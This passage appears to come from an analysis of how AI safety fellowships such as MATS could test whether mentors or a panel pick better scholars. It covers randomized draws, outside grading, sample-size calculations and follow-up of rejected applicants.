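A program could learn more by testing the cases where mentors and a panel disagree:

1. The mentor and the panel rank the same applicants without seeing each other's lists.
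2. If both would give a place to the same person, that person gets it and doesn't count in the test.
3. If they prefer different people and the mentor is willing to supervise either, a random draw decides.
4. After the program, two outside researchers grade each scholar's work without knowing who chose them.

The draw makes the two groups comparable, and every scholar works under a mentor who took part in the choice. The mentor gives up little, since both candidates were acceptable. But the test covers only fairly close decisions, so it can't show what would happen if a panel could overrule mentors completely.

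A simpler version would pick at random among applicants the mentor considers almost equal. Mentors might accept this more readily, but it would only show whether their small distinctions matter, not whether a panel would choose better.

The program needs outside graders because mentors will remember whom they preferred. If two graders each spent an hour per scholar, assessing 152 scholars would take 304 hours in total. The program could also ask mentors for ratings and compare them with the graders' scores. If mentors rated their own picks more generously than the graders did, but not the panel's picks, the difference would directly measure escalation bias.

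The number of scholars needed depends on how large a difference the program wants to detect. For two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the grades and d is the difference between the groups' averages. The table assumes that outside grades vary as much as mentors' ratings do, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The last column shows what the program would need if the panel chose only one scholar in ten.

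| Difference on a 10-point scale | Scholars per group | Total, equal groups | Total, one in ten chosen by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 | 38 | 106 |
| 0.5 points | 76 | 152 | 422 |
| 0.25 points | 304 | 608 | 1,690 |

A difference of a quarter of a point is realistic. If mentors' judgments had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance and a panel's had a correlation of 0.4, and each selected the top 5%, the mentors' scholars would be better by about that much. If half the places in a cohort of 120 met the conditions for a draw, MATS would need three cohorts, about a year at its 2026 pace, to detect a difference of half a point, and more than ten cohorts to detect a quarter of a point.

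Filling a few places centrally would be easier to organize, but it would take much longer to show a difference. With 12 such places per cohort, it would take four cohorts to detect a difference of half a point and 15 to detect a quarter of a point. The scholars in those places would also need mentors who had not picked them, and a disappointed mentor might give them less time.

A pooled stream could avoid this problem because its mentors meet the scholars after admission. The stream could choose half of the scholars and a panel could choose the other half, without telling the mentors who chose whom. This would be the fairest comparison, but it would test the stream's joint choice rather than the judgment of individual mentors.

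A program could also admit more of the people it assesses. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* describes a student fellowship that, after two years, had found no evidence that its interview scores predicted how engaged participants became. The fellowship then admitted everyone it interviewed, which also let it see how people with low scores turned out. MATS can't do the same on a large scale, because its streams engaged with 519 people in summer 2026 and it had places for about 120.

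An easier check would be to follow up people who didn't get places. In summer 2026, 678 people reached the streams without receiving an offer, and 63 of them were on at least one mentor's list. It would be better to compare the 63 with the other 615, matched by composite score, than with MATS scholars, because the second comparison would mix the quality of the choice with the benefit of the program. If the 63 later do better research than the matched group, mentors noticed something that the composite missed. Looking up the papers and jobs of all 678 would take 113 hours, at ten minutes each. Assuming about 30% of them published, the check could detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in publication rates. It wouldn't show whether mentors choose better than a human panel, and some of the 63 may have gained a place later or joined another fellowship.

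Average results may also miss what matters most. According to a comment in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, the top one to five scholars plausibly account for most of a cohort's impact, though this is difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program. A panel could choose scholars with better average results while mentors choose more of the exceptional ones, or the reverse. If 4% of one group's scholars and 8% of the other's were exceptional, a program would need about 550 scholars per group to detect the difference reliably. MATS, SPAR and Astra could reach that number sooner by running the same test and pooling their results, but they would first have to agree on what counts as exceptional research.
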